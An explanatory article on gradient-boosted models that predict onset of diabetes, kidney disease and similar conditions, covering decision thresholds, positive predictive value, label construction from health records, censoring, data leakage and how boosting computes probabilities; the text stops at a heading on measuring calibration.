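# Gradient-boosted models that predict the onset of chronic disease: decision thresholds, false positives and the limits of validation scores

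## What an onset-prediction model does in screening

An onset-prediction model estimates the probability that a person without a disease will develop it within a stated period, called the prediction horizon. Researchers build these models for common conditions that develop slowly, such as type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and cardiovascular disease. Identifying people who are likely to fall ill gives a health service years to offer them advice, monitoring or a drug. Many recent models use gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, while older ones mostly use regression.

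In screening, the model uses a person's records to estimate their probability of developing the disease. The service flags everyone whose probability is at or above a chosen value, called the decision threshold. People who are flagged then get a further test, a place on a prevention programme or a prescription.

### From record to flag

*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model Using Administrative Health Data* (Ravaut, Harish and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of this kind for type 2 diabetes, built from the records of Ontario's public health insurance system, which cover virtually every resident. The model uses two years of each person's history, summarised in more than 300 features that cover age, sex, country of origin, neighbourhood deprivation, doctor and hospital visits, existing conditions, prescriptions and laboratory results. It estimates the probability that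 diabetes will begin in a particular three-month window five years later. The team simulated a service that rescored the whole population every quarter as new data arrived.

Gradient boosting adds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It suits health records because trees can handle numbers, categories and yes-or-no entries together, and because the common software packages can score a person whose record has gaps. Such gaps are normal. In Ontario, for example, only 23.4% of patients had any laboratory values, and only people over 65 had a prescription history.

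Choosing cutoffs for the resulting probabilities is a separate decision. Ravaut and colleagues ranked people by predicted risk and labelled the top 1% high risk, the next 5% moderate, the next 15% low and the remaining 79% negligible. In *Prediction of type 2 diabetes mellitus onset using logistic regression-based scorecards*, Edlitz and Segal (2022) studied volunteers from UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about half a million people. They used a simple score based on age, sex and body measurements to divide the volunteers into three groups, whose risk of diabetes over roughly seven years was about 1%, 5% and 9%. Either team could have flagged half or twice as many people by moving the cutoffs, without changing the scores.

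### From flag to action

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to England's health service, sets out a two-stage pathway for diabetes in *Type 2 diabetes* (2012). General practices first run a validated risk tool over their patients' electronic records. People flagged with a high score are then offered a blood test, either fasting glucose or HbA1c (glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months).

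The next step depends on the blood result. If HbA1c is below 42 mmol/mol, the person gets a brief lifestyle intervention and the offer of a new assessment within three years. If it is between 42 and 47, the person is considered at high risk, and the practice offers a blood test every year and a referral to an intensive lifestyle-change programme. The programme's groups of 10 to 15 people meet at least eight times over 9 to 18 months, for at least 16 hours in total. If the result is 48 or above and the person has no symptoms, the practice repeats the test and treats diabetes if the second result confirms it. A false positive from the risk tool therefore leads at first to one blood test.

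For heart disease and stroke, there are fewer steps between the prediction and the offer of a drug. In its guideline on cardiovascular disease, NICE tells practices to estimate risk from existing records and to invite people whose ten-year risk is 10% or more for a full assessment. Practices then offer a daily statin to those who still score 10% or more on QRISK3, the recommended risk calculator, if lifestyle change has not worked or is unsuitable. No later test can confirm that a heart attack was on its way, so the estimated probability largely determines who is offered the drug. The guideline committee agreed that no tool is very good at distinguishing people who will have a cardiovascular event from those who will not, but still judged the tools useful for guiding decisions.

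Some models belong in neither pathway. Ravaut and colleagues wrote that they intended the Ontario model for planners deciding where to spend money on prevention, not for the care of individual patients. An error there misdirects a budget before it affects any individual patient.

### Future onset and disease already present

A diagnostic model estimates whether a condition is present now, and a prognostic model estimates whether an outcome will occur later. An onset-prediction model is therefore prognostic. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for prediction research, distinguishes the two types. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the companion tool for judging study quality, classes screening for existing disease as diagnostic. *An XGBoost-based model for detecting undiagnosed type 2 diabetes* (Xiao, Xi and colleagues, 2026)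 presents a diagnostic model built from routine physical and lifestyle data. It uses the same boosting software as the Ontario model and addresses the same disease, but the Ontario model is prognostic.

The difference between detecting diabetes and predicting its onset matters to the person flagged, because someone who already has the disease needs diagnosis and treatment, and it is too late for a prevention programme. It also matters to anyone checking the model, since a blood test today can show whether a diagnostic model was right, while a five-year forecast takes five years to check.

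Health records make it hard to separate predicting a disease from detecting one that is already present, because they give the date a clinician recorded the disease, which can be long after it began. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, could check for this delay because UK Biobank tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among participants whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% already had HbA1c in the diabetes range on the day they enrolled, compared with 13% of those first recorded two to five years after enrolment. A single reading is not a diagnosis, and some of these values would have fallen below the diabetes range on a repeat test. Even so, a model that predicts diabetes codes in the next year is largely detecting existing diabetes, though less so over longer horizons.

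Researchers can reduce the number of participants with undiagnosed diabetes by testing people before they enter the study. Edlitz and Segal excluded people whose HbA1c was already at the diagnostic level (6.5%, or 48 mmol/mol), who had a past diagnosis, or who were taking diabetes drugs. In the English pathway, the second-stage blood test similarly separates flagged people who already have diabetes from those who may develop it.

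### Counting right and wrong flags

The effects of a threshold are easier to see in an invented population of 100,000 adults without the disease, of whom 4,000 will develop it within five years. The five-year incidence, the share who develop the disease in that time, is 4%. Real figures vary widely. In Edlitz and Segal's cohort, 1.79% developed diabetes over about seven years. *Development of a 5-Year Risk Prediction Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at 5% to 10% a year for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but still below the diagnostic level.

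Suppose a service screens these 100,000 people with a reasonably good model and flags everyone whose predicted probability is 10% or more. Five years later, each person falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, depending on whether the service flagged them and whether they developed the disease.

| | Develops the disease | Does not develop it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,640 true positives | 7,680 false positives | 9,320 |
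| Not flagged | 2,360 false negatives | 88,320 true negatives | 90,680 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of future cases that the model flags, here 1,640 of 4,000, or 41%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 88,320 of 96,000, or 92%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to develop the disease, here 1,640 of 9,320, or 18%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV more clinically relevant than sensitivity or specificity. At the time of the prediction, doctor and patient know only that the model has flagged the patient. PPV describes people who have been flagged, while sensitivity and specificity describe people grouped by an outcome that nobody knows yet.

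Two further measures need no threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank future cases above non-cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen future case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of disease. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten of the people given a probability of 10% develop the disease. A model can rank people well and still give all of them probabilities that are far too high.

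The model in the example has perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.80, which is ordinary for the field. The Ontario diabetes model also reached 0.80. In *Developing Machine Learning Algorithms on Routinely Collected Administrative Health Data*, Harish, Ravaut and colleagues (2022) reported AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 for four boosted models from the same group.

To get from an AUC to counts of people, one more assumption is necessary, namely that the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread among future cases and non-cases. An AUC of 0.80 then places the average future case 1.19 standard deviations above the average non-case (√2 × 0.842, where 0.842 is the point below which 80% of a standard normal distribution lies). Write s for a person's score, in standard deviations above the average non-case. Calibration ties each score to a probability:

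log odds of disease = ln(0.04 / 0.96) + 1.19 × s − 1.19² / 2

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which corresponds to a score of s = 1.42. About 8% of non-cases score higher than that, so the specificity is about 92%. Future cases score 1.19 on average, and 41% of them score above 1.42.

### The same model at three thresholds

The table below shows the same calculation at other thresholds, with the model and the people unchanged. The first two rows use sensitivity and specificity rounded to whole percentages.

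| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True positives | False positives | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 72% | 72% | 2,880 | 26,880 | 1,120 | 10% |
| 10% | 41% | 92% | 1,640 | 7,680 | 2,360 | 18% |
| 50% | about 2% | above 99.9% | about 75 | about 50 | about 3,925 | about 60% |

At a threshold of 4%, the service flags nearly 30,000 people, three in ten of the population, and finds most of the future cases. At 10%, it flags fewer than a third as many people and misses more than half of the cases. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 4% finds 1,240 more cases and adds 19,200 false positives, roughly 15 for each extra case. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the people flagged, because an unnecessary blood test is less of a burden than years on an unnecessary drug.

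The PPV in each row is higher than the threshold because the threshold is the lowest risk that gets flagged, while the PPV is the average risk of everyone flagged. In a calibrated model, the PPV can therefore fall below the threshold only by chance. If a service flags people at "10% risk or more" and only 5% of them develop the disease, its probabilities were too high.

Much machine-learning software turns a probability into a yes or a no at 50% by default. When only 4% of people will develop a disease, hardly anyone has an even chance of it, so a calibrated model rarely gives a probability that high. As the 50% row shows, the service would flag about 125 people out of 100,000 at that threshold and miss 98% of the future cases.

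Overall accuracy, the share of people the model classifies correctly, does not reveal this failure. It is 72% at the 4% threshold, 90% at 10% and 96% at 50%, so accuracy is highest at the threshold that finds almost nobody. A rule that flagged no one would also be 96% accurate. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, makes the same point about screening for rare conditions, where a model can reach high accuracy by assigning every patient to the majority class.

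### Why PPV falls when the disease is rarer

Sensitivity describes future cases only and specificity describes non-cases only, so neither contains any information about how many of each there are. PPV mixes the two groups and depends on their sizes. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) / (sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence))

With the 10% row of the table, at an incidence of 4%:

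PPV = (0.41 × 0.04) / (0.41 × 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.96) = 0.0164 / 0.0932 = 18%

Now keep the sensitivity and specificity as they are and move to a population where 1% develop the disease:

PPV = (0.41 × 0.01) / (0.41 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.99) = 0.0041 / 0.0833 = 5%

In 100,000 people, true positives drop from 1,640 to 410 because there are only a quarter as many cases to find. False positives rise slightly, from 7,680 to 7,920, because slightly more people will stay well. The service flags almost as many people as before, but only about one in twenty of them will develop the disease, down from more than one in six.

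This 5% is also below the nominal threshold of 10%, so the model is no longer calibrated. A score that corresponded to a 10% risk in the first population corresponds to a risk of about 2.6% in the second, but an unchanged model would still output 10%.

PPV rises when the disease is more common among the people screened. If 5% of people with prediabetes progress each year, about 23% will have done so after five years, and the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 60%. That figure is only a rough guide, since a model is unlikely to keep exactly the same sensitivity and specificity among people already selected for raised blood sugar. In a real example, Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a diagnostic model for ovarian tumours, on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, a PPV of 72%.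 Its specificity at that threshold was only 64%, compared with 92% in the invented population, where the PPV was 18%.

The prediction horizon also affects incidence and what counts as a false positive. More people develop diabetes in ten years than in five. If a five-year model flags someone who is diagnosed in year six, that counts as a false positive, even though few patients would consider the warning wrong.

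### What a single AUC leaves open

These differences have little to do with the AUC. The Ontario model had an AUC of 0.80 in data where 0.2% of the quarterly records led to a diagnosis in the target window. The body-measurement scorecard of Edlitz and Segal reached 0.81 in a cohort where 1.79% developed diabetes. *Risk stratification at prediabetes onset and association with diabetes outcomes* reports an AUC of 0.816 for a boosted model in American patients who already had prediabetes. The three models discriminate about equally well, but a flag with 41% sensitivity and 92% specificity would be right about 1% of the time at the Ontario incidence, and more than half the time among people with prediabetes who progress at the rates that Zhang and colleagues cite.

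Even within one population, a model with an AUC of 0.80 can produce 26,880 false positives and find 72% of future cases at one threshold, or produce 50 false positives and miss 98% of future cases at another. Van Calster and colleagues state that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful, because the measure doesn't account for the harm done by false positives and missed cases. Assessing the safety of an onset-prediction model therefore requires knowing how many people a given threshold will flag correctly and incorrectly in the population where the service uses it, and what then happens to them and to the people it misses.

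## What the model is trained to predict

A gradient-boosted model learns from examples that pair a person's past record with a label, which is 1 if the disease followed and 0 if it did not. Health records rarely show when diabetes or kidney disease began, so researchers construct the label from diagnosis codes, prescriptions and dates. The model's probabilities and AUC refer to this label, so they describe the disease itself only as far as the label matches it.

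### Building the label from dated records

*An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* (Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to three choices: who enters the study and on what date, which medical event counts as the outcome, and over what period it counts. The entry date is the index date, when a service would make the prediction. The inputs come from a stretch of history before that date, called the look-back window, and data from after the index date determine the label. Some designs also leave a gap, called a buffer, between the end of the look-back window and the start of the period in which onset counts.

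In the Ontario diabetes model, the buffer between the history and the target window is five years. Ravaut and colleagues made a new example from each person every quarter, so the 1.66 million people in the training set yielded 12.9 million examples, of which 23,979 were labeled 1.

Deciding what counts as onset takes judgement. In their UK Biobank study, Jeong and colleagues defined onset as the earliest diagnosis code in a general practice, hospital or death record, or the earliest relevant prescription. Their list for kidney disease had 204 codes from two coding systems, including codes for disease stages that UK Biobank's own conversion table omits. For diabetes, they counted glucose-lowering drugs but excluded GLP-1 drugs at weight-loss doses, which people without diabetes also take.

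Exclusions also affect the label. Ravaut and colleagues removed 191,999 people whose last contact with the health system came before the earliest target window. Those people could not have received a diagnosis code in the window, so a label of 0 would have been little evidence that they did not develop the disease. But a service making predictions today would have to score everyone, because no one can know which patients will still be seeing a doctor in five years.

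### People who leave and people who die

A yes-or-no label assigns 0 both to someone who stayed well for five years and to someone who moved away in year two and may have fallen ill since. The second person's follow-up is incomplete, which statisticians call censoring.

Suppose that 20,000 people in the invented population of 100,000 leave at random moments during the five years. About 400 of the 800 future cases among them will be diagnosed before they leave. If researchers keep everyone and label the other 400 as 0, the apparent incidence is 3.6% instead of 4%. If they discard all the leavers, it stays at 4%, but only because the leavers here were no sicker than anyone else. If they discard only the leavers without a diagnosis, it rises to 4.5%, because all the observed cases remain in a smaller population.

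Reps and colleagues tested these options on 86,360 American patients with depression, with nausea within three years as the outcome. They simulated the missing follow-up so that every patient's outcome was known, then hid part of it. The choice hardly affected discrimination when patients left at random, but discarding only the leavers without the outcome did worse when sicker patients left more often. The team advises keeping leavers in the training data and testing the model both with and without them. That may be enough for ranking people, but as *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) points out, counting censored people as event-free still biases the model.

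Over long horizons, the bias can move many people across a threshold. The University of Manchester's *‘Revolutionary’ algorithms underestimate risk to patients* compares the cardiovascular calculator QRISK, which accounts for censoring, with machine-learning models, many of which cannot. Of 223,815 patients whose QRISK risk was above 7.5%, the machine-learning models would put 57.8% below that level. Censoring may not explain the whole difference, because the machine-learning models' predictions also differed from one another. The BMJ's *Further scrutiny needed before they are used to make clinical decisions* (2020) reports the researchers' advice not to apply such models to long-term risks "without considering censoring".

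Boosted models can use weights to account for people whose follow-up ended early without an event. Jeong and colleagues gave these people no weight and gave extra weight to similar people who remained under observation. If only half of a group remained for five years, each person who remained counts twice. The method assumes that, within each group, those who left had the same risk as those who stayed.

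Someone who dies of another cause can no longer develop diabetes, so a label of 0 is correct. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) prove in *Competing Risks* that treating the death as censoring, as if the person had moved away and remained at risk, overestimates the risk of disease. The error, as a fraction of the estimated risk, equals the probability of another event coming first among people who would otherwise have developed the disease within the horizon. If one in five of those people dies first, a true risk of 4% is estimated as 5%. The error is therefore largest in groups with high death rates, and a more flexible model does not remove it. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of 50 medical papers in which 70% had competing events, and more than half of those papers handled them inadequately.

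### Inputs that give the answer away

The look-back window can contain signs of a disease that has not yet been given a diagnosis code. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used boosted trees to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure. The AUC was 0.917 in the original cohort and 0.870 in a later one. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, found that five of the top six inputs in the published ranking were common blood-pressure drugs. Many of the people taking them probably already had high blood pressure without a code for it. These drugs have other uses, and the critics had no AUC for a model without them, so it is unknown how much the AUC was inflated. Testing on a later cohort could not expose the problem, because prescriptions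 could precede codes there too.

Test orders can have a similar effect. A doctor who suspects diabetes orders an HbA1c test, and the order enters the record before the diagnosis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary leakage, where the inputs contain information that was not available at the time of prediction. A live system could legitimately use the test order, but its predictions would then partly reflect a doctor's suspicion. It might do much worse on people whom no doctor suspects of being ill, the group that screening is for. Jeong and colleagues mention a sepsis model that performed much worse when its evaluators considered only the time before treatment began.

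Leakage can produce very high validation scores. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used billing codes alone to predict deaths in hospital and reached AUCs of about 0.97. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, and the most informative ones included brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, 37 used codes of this kind. Models of disease onset predict events further in the future, but their developers can still mistake the date of a visit for the date on which the information became available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each entry.

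Where researchers end the look-back window can also reveal the label. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes datasets in which the history of each positive case stops at the event, while that of each negative case runs to the end of the hospital stay, so the length of the history helps to predict the label.

In models that predict kidney disease, the same blood test may serve as both input and label, which is a form of leakage. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found an average accuracy of 95.5% in those with high leakage and 80.2% in those with none. This is weak evidence that leakage raises accuracy, since the studies used different datasets, some with only a few hundred patients. Creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function,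 and an earlier reading is a reasonable input for predicting later onset. The prediction is circular only when the reading that defines the disease is also an input.

A buffer keeps most of the test orders and early treatment that lead up to a diagnosis out of the model's input, but it also excludes the patient's most recent history.

### Disease without a diagnosis code

A label can be free of leaks and still measure the wrong thing. In 2019, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model that used healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs. The model underestimated the needs of Black patients, as Jeanselme and colleagues recount. A diagnosis code measures disease more directly than costs do, but a person usually gets one only after seeing a doctor, being tested and having the result recorded as a diagnosis.

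Jeong and colleagues measured how many people this process leaves out by comparing UK Biobank's enrolment blood tests with the medical records of 186,449 participants. They assessed kidney function using the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which shows how well the kidneys filter blood, and required a low value on two separate markers.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
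| Result in the disease range | HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol or more | Both eGFR values below 60 | Haemoglobin below 12 g/dL (women) or 13 g/dL (men) |
| Participants in that range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Of these, no diagnosis or treatment on record | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Of those without a record, share who gained one within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

The definition of a record affects these shares. Without prescriptions and self-reported medication, the figure for anaemia rises from 62% to 73%.

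General practices retested between 85% and 97% of the unrecorded participants, depending on the condition, so a lack of testing is not the main reason for the delay. Within a year of a first abnormal result in general practice, 81% of participants with values in the diabetes range had a diagnosis or treatment on record, compared with only 37% in the kidney disease range and 38% in the anaemia range. Some doctors may have judged a borderline value not worth a diagnosis, which would fit the rise in five-year recording of anaemia from 23% for the mildest cases to 54% for the most severe. Even so, after a second abnormal haemoglobin result at least 90 days later, only 24% had a record within a year.

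The team then trained boosted models on the same inputs, which included demographics, use of healthcare and a year of diagnosis codes but none of the enrolment blood results. The models differed only in the training label and, for some labels, the people used for training. The team applied each model to held-out participants with no record of the condition and counted how many disease-range values would turn up if the highest-scoring 10% were tested.

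| Training label | Diabetes, found per 1,000 tested | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnosis or treatment | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Recorded, or in the disease range at enrolment (combined) | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| New record within five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Enrolment blood result | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with blood results in the diabetes range than models trained on the blood results themselves. They found 23% fewer for kidney disease and 29% fewer for anaemia. The anaemia gap grew to 48% under a stricter limit, haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, so borderline results do not explain the gap.

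These are diagnostic models, so the 23% to 29% does not carry over directly to onset prediction. The label that most resembles an onset label is a new record within five years. For diabetes, which doctors record fairly quickly, this label matched the blood results, but for anaemia it was little better than the existing records.

### When later diagnoses are the test

Many "new" diagnoses are of disease that was already there. Of the diabetes records made in the first year, 48% belonged to people already in the diabetes range at enrolment, and another 26% belonged to people in the range just below. The share already in the diabetes range at enrolment fell to 4% for diabetes first recorded after five to eight years. Over the first five years, these people accounted for roughly 1,000 of 4,374 new diabetes records, or 23%. A five-year onset label would count all of them as future cases.

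Scoring models against later diagnoses can also lead to choosing the wrong model. The next table gives the AUC of the four anaemia models, measured against haemoglobin at enrolment and against a new anaemia record within five years.

| Training label | AUC against haemoglobin at enrolment | AUC against a new record within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnosis or treatment | 0.655 | 0.642 |
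| Combined | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| New record within five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |
| Enrolment blood result | 0.710 | 0.634 |

For anaemia, the best and worst models swapped places depending on whether they were scored on finding low haemoglobin or on predicting later diagnoses. A team with only health records would have only the scores in the right-hand column, so it would choose the wrong model for finding undiagnosed anaemia. For kidney disease, the models trained on blood results and on new records also swapped places, but by smaller margins. For diabetes, these two models were about equally good at finding high HbA1c.

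### Who the models missed

Changing the label also changed which participants were selected for testing. Among non-white participants with no record of diabetes, the model trained on records selected 26% and found 32% of those with diabetes-range HbA1c. The model trained on blood results selected 74% and found 89%. Among white participants, both models found 18% of those with diabetes-range HbA1c, so the improvement for diabetes came entirely from non-white participants.

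That result needs some caution because it rests on 157 people, and HbA1c tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. Only about 3% of the non-white participants selected by either model had a diabetes-range value, so the higher recall came from testing far more people, using a single cutoff for all groups.

The share of anaemia cases found also rose in other groups, from 25% to 43% among people under 55 and from 12% to 23% among men. For kidney disease, the share fell from 12% to 4% among people under 55, but that group had only 48 cases.

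Incomplete recording sometimes affected disadvantaged groups less. Among people with unrecorded anaemia, 36% of the most deprived fifth had it recorded within five years, compared with 25% of the least deprived fifth. The figures were 44% for non-white participants and 30% for white participants. Differences in severity did not explain either gap, and the study could not establish what did.

The blood results are an imperfect reference too. Among participants whose condition was still unrecorded and who had a repeat test some years later, only 43% of those with diabetes-range values and 26% of those with anaemia-range values remained in that range. The diabetes figure is based on only 23 people. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, and the team did not test the models outside that cohort. The study also could not show whether finding these people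 earlier would have improved their health.

### False positives and AUC when the label is wrong

If the label comes from diagnosis codes, a "false positive" is a flagged person without a code, who may still have the disease. Suppose that only 2,800 of the 4,000 future cases in the invented population receive a code within five years, and that the model's score is unrelated to which cases receive one. At the 10% threshold, the model flags 1,640 future cases. About 1,148 of them receive a code, and the other 492 count as false positives even though they develop the disease. The measured PPV is therefore 12% instead of the true 18%.

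The AUC falls only slightly, from 0.800 to 0.796. The 1,200 cases without a code are little more than 1% of the people labelled 0, so they barely affect the comparison between cases and non-cases.

Selective recording can even raise the measured AUC, because the cases the model ranks badly may be the ones missing from the codes. Suppose the 2,800 coded cases are people who see doctors often, and the model scores them above a random non-case 86% of the time. The 1,200 uncoded cases rarely see a doctor, and the model scores them above a random non-case 66% of the time. The true AUC is the average over all 4,000 cases, 0.80, but a test against the codes would give about 0.86.

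Disease that was already present causes the opposite error. If 23% of the 4,000 already had the disease on the day of the prediction, as in the UK Biobank figures for diabetes, that would be 920 people. Any of them the model flagged would count as true positives, even though it was too late to prevent the disease.

### Repairing the label

The most direct remedy is to train on measurements taken from everyone, as Jeong and colleagues did with the enrolment assays. With boosting, the assay label worked best for kidney disease and anaemia, and about as well as the five-year label for diabetes. But this approach needs a large sample. A logistic regression for kidney disease that used all the inputs gained nothing from the assay label, probably because each training set had only about 500 unrecorded cases.

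Combined labels count people as cases if they have either a recorded diagnosis or disease-range test results. In gradient-boosted models, this closed part of the gap. Models trained on recorded diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models trained on the combined label. This comparison is cleaner than the one with assay-trained models, because both sets of models used the same training population, whereas the assay-trained models learned only from people without a recorded diagnosis.

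Propensity correction keeps the recorded diagnoses but adjusts for how likely a case is to be on record. Let g be the probability that a person with given characteristics has a record, and c the probability of a record among similar people who have the condition. For someone without a record, the probability of having the condition is then:

g × (1 − c) / (c × (1 − g))

Two people with no recorded diagnosis can both have g = 10% but differ in their probability of having the condition. If doctors record 90% of cases among people like the first, that person's probability is about 1%. If doctors record only 30% of cases among people like the second, that person's probability is 26%. A model trained on records alone would rank the two equally.

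With boosting and a reduced set of inputs, the correction raised the yield for anaemia from 67 to 81 cases per 1,000 tests, compared with 90 when the model was trained directly on the assays. It raised the yield for kidney disease from 14.3 to 16.6, close to the 17.4 from direct training. For diabetes, the correction made almost no difference with boosting but helped a logistic regression.

The correction still needs blood results from some people to estimate c. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried to do without blood results in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. They modelled kidney disease as a hidden state inferred from patterns of testing and diagnosis, so their results depend on assumptions about how those patterns arise.

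A health service may not need to test everyone. Jeong and colleagues repeated the exercise using logistic regression and assays from a random 10% of the training participants. For anaemia, a model trained directly on these assays found 66 cases per 1,000 tests, compared with 57 for a model trained on everyone's recorded diagnoses. For diabetes, the figures were 16.8 and 15.6. The model for kidney disease did no better, probably because the sample contained only about 50 unrecorded cases.

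## How gradient boosting produces a probability, and what distorts it

A boosting algorithm assigns each labelled record a probability that the label is 1. The standard form is trained to match these probabilities to how often the label is 1, and with enough data they usually come close. Several common training choices, most of them meant to help with rare diseases, move the probabilities far from those frequencies while hardly changing the AUC.

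### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm gives each person a score in log odds, because any such score can be converted to a probability between 0 and 1. It measures error by log loss, which is −ln(p) for someone who develops the disease and −ln(1 − p) for someone who does not, where p is the predicted probability of disease. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. For a person who falls ill, a prediction of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, while a prediction of 50% gives a loss of 0.7.

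Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Give everyone the same starting score, the log odds of the overall rate.
2. Convert each score to a probability and subtract it from the outcome, which is 1 or 0. This difference, the residual, is the negative gradient of the log loss: it gives the direction in which to move the score, and how strongly.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the residuals, so that each of its end groups, or leaves, contains people with similar residuals.
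4. Calculate a step for each leaf: the sum of its residuals divided by the sum of p × (1 − p).
5. Multiply the step by a fraction called the learning rate, add it to the score of everyone in the leaf, and return to step 2.

After the last tree, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−score).

This example shows two rounds of boosting on six invented people, two of whom develop diabetes. The model has two inputs, HbA1c in mmol/mol and body mass index (BMI). Each tree makes a single split, and the learning rate is 0.5.

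| Person | HbA1c | BMI | Develops diabetes | Start | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 22 | No | 33% | 19% | 9% |
| B | 35 | 35 | No | 33% | 19% | 25% |
| C | 36 | 31 | No | 33% | 19% | 25% |
| D | 40 | 28 | Yes | 33% | 51% | 60% |
| E | 41 | 24 | No | 33% | 51% | 31% |
| F | 45 | 33 | Yes | 33% | 51% | 60% |

The overall rate is 2 in 6, so everyone starts with a log-odds score of ln(0.5) = −0.69. The residuals are +0.67 for D and F and −0.33 for the others. The split that best separates them is HbA1c at 38. Above it, the residuals of D, E and F add up to 1 and their values of p × (1 − p) add up to 0.67. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a step of 1.5. Below the split, the step is −1.5. Adding half of each step to the starting score gives 0.06 and −1.44, or probabilities of 51% and 19%.

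E, who has a high HbA1c but stays well, now has the largest error. The residuals are −0.51 for E, +0.49 for D and F, and −0.19 for the rest, and the best split is at a BMI of 26. The step for A and E is −0.71 / 0.40 = −1.74, halved to −0.87. The step for the other four is 0.59 / 0.81 = 0.73, halved to 0.36. E drops back to 31%, while D and F rise to 60%.

Real models take smaller steps and use more trees. *Estimating Calibrated Risks Using Focal Loss and Gradient-Boosted Trees* (2025), which predicts diabetes status in a survey and cancer after lung transplants, searched over models with 20 to 300 trees, each up to eight levels deep, and learning rates up to about 0.14.

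### Overfitting and early stopping

If the six-person example ran for hundreds more rounds, the predicted probabilities for D and F would approach 100% and those for the other four would approach 0%. The log loss on these six people would keep falling, but six people are too few to justify such confidence, and the model would do badly on a seventh. This is called overfitting, and in a risk model it typically produces probabilities that are too extreme in both directions.

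Early stopping limits the problem by ending training when the log loss stops improving on people whom the algorithm did not train on. In *Gradient boosting decision tree becomes more reliable than logistic regression*, Seto, Oyama and colleagues (2022) stopped adding trees after 30 rounds in a row without improvement. Developers also limit the depth of the trees, shrink the leaf values, or train each tree on a random part of the data.

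The number of boosting rounds can greatly affect how accurate the probabilities are. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) increased the number from 10 to 500 on five public datasets, the largest with 8,000 records, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 6 to 12.5 percentage points. Overfitting of small datasets is a likelier explanation than Liu's conclusion that poor calibration is inherent to boosting, because Seto and colleagues, who used early stopping and far more data, obtained a gap of about 0.2 points.

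### Missing values and the default branch

When a tree splits on HbA1c, it must also send people without an HbA1c result down one of the two branches. During training, XGBoost, a widely used boosting package, tries sending all of them left and then all of them right, and keeps the direction that lowers the loss more. When the model is in use, everyone with a missing HbA1c value follows this default branch at that split.

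This works because a missing test result often carries information about risk. Suppose doctors have tested 20,000 of the 100,000 people in the invented population. Of those tested, 10% will develop the disease, compared with 2.5% of the 80,000 who were not. A missing result then indicates lower risk, so the model lowers the probability.

How well a missing test result predicts lower risk depends on why it is missing. Suppose a laboratory changes its software and the results of 10,000 tested people stop reaching the record. Those people still have a 10% risk, but a model relying on this input alone would estimate their risk at 2.5%, as if their doctors had seen no reason to test. About 1,000 of them will develop the disease, and a service with a 10% threshold would flag none of them. In practice, other inputs would partly correct the estimate.

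Switching to testing everyone causes a different error. In the training data, a normal HbA1c came from someone whose doctor had a reason to test, and that reason may have raised their risk. After the switch, most normal results come from people with no such reason, so the model can overestimate their risk. The software doesn't report an error in either case, and a validation study done before the change wouldn't reveal the problem.

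### Measuring calibration

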